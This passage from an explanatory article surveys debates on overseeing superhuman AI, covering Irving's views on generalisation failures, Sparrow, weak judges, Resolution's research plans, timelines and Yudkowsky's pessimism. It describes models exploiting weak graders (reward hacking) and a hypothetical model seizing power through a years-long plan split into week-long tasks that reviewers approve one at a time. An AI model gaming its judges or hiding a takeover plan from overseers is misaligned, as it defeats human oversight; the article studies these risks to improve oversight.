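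Irving told 80,000 Hours that he and Amodei had already disagreed about this in 2018 or 2019, when both worked at OpenAI. As he remembers it, Amodei expected that a model trained on plenty of good behaviour would keep behaving well as it became more capable. Irving expects a sudden change once models become better than people at most tasks, because all the training data and evidence so far come from below that level.

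Irving gave an example from Sparrow, a model he worked on at DeepMind around 2022. It had learned to avoid racist remarks when answering factual questions, but after the team trained it to write poetry, it would readily write horrible racist poems. Sparrow was far weaker than current models, and Irving accepts that generalisation may improve with capability, but he thinks companies rely on generalisation too much.

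Another of Irving's examples is about judges weaker than the model. If a program learns the board game Go by playing against an opponent of fixed strength, it will soon find moves that beat that opponent but would lose to a better one. Irving, once a strong amateur, says the same thing happens to him when he plays too many weak opponents. A model trained to satisfy an expert or an AI judge can pick up bad habits in the same way.

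The interviewer recalled an argument by Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind, that models will mostly train on tasks lasting a week or at most a month, which is too short for seizing power to be a useful strategy. Irving thinks this is mistaken because people can carry out a plan lasting years as a series of week-long tasks. A model that has learned to plan, work for a week and correct its errors might be able to do the same. If a developer's experts judge each week's work separately, they could approve every step of such a plan without noticing it.

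Paul Christiano, another co-author of the original debate proposal, helped invent RLHF and recently joined OpenAI's board. He discussed the question in November 2026 with Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*. In Patel's summary of his position, fixing reward hacks and building better graders will help for the next few generations of models, but no single current approach has a better than even chance of keeping superintelligence under control. (Superintelligence means AI that is much better than people at almost everything.)

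A few generations could pass quickly. Christiano put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if development doesn't slow down, while Irving's most likely estimate was two to three years. Both said they were very uncertain, and Irving said it could take 10 or 20 years. Someone who expects it to take that long can reasonably focus on better graders and more expert labels for now. If the shorter estimates are right, researchers would have to solve the remaining problems in debate and similar methods while companies were still improving their graders.

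Irving wants researchers to look for those problems in advance. No current oversight method definitely works for systems far beyond human ability, even in a simplified mathematical model, and he thinks the obstacles may not show up in experiments until it is too late to deal with them calmly. His new organisation, Resolution, plans to study them through theory and through small experiments designed to reproduce a particular obstacle. Barnes and Christiano's experiments with human debaters give some support for this approach. They revealed the problem of obfuscated arguments in 2020, and Irving says there is still no good solution.

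Irving thinks the safest training methods may be 2 to 10 times slower than the alternatives, which is another reason to prepare early. A company racing its competitors would find it hard to accept such a delay, but it might be able to during a temporary pause that governments helped arrange. The company would need to know by then which method to use.

The main argument for waiting is that experimental results with today's models may not hold for better ones. Irving himself says that models can't yet sustain a debate for more than a couple of turns before their accuracy declines, whereas people can argue for hours. Researchers who wait will have more suitable models to test. This is a good reason to delay choosing a final method, but not to delay the theoretical work, which doesn't depend on how well current models debate.

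Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI companies' safety plans, is much more pessimistic. According to gustaf's *Transcript* (2026), he opened a public debate with Irving in August 2026 by saying that aligning superintelligence was probably beyond the reach of current human institutions or anything close to them. Irving used a hand signal to show that he strongly disagreed. In *The Problem* (2025), Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, including Yudkowsky, write that human extinction is the expected outcome if researchers build superintelligence with anything like current methods and understanding.

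If Yudkowsky is right, neither expert labels nor the oversight methods that companies are likely to develop will be sufficient for systems more capable than any person, and the sensible response is to avoid building them. Irving also thinks that development should slow down now, but he believes research could still find methods that work. Their disagreement is about these more capable systems, so it doesn't settle whether a developer should pay experts to review this year's coding agents.

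Even a developer who is satisfied with expert labels has a practical reason to test oversight methods now. Sandwiching experiments, which Bowkis and colleagues also recommend, need experts who can mark the results, and such experts still exist for long software projects and research reports. Once models produce work that no specialist can assess, researchers will have far fewer ways to find out which oversight methods give the right answer.
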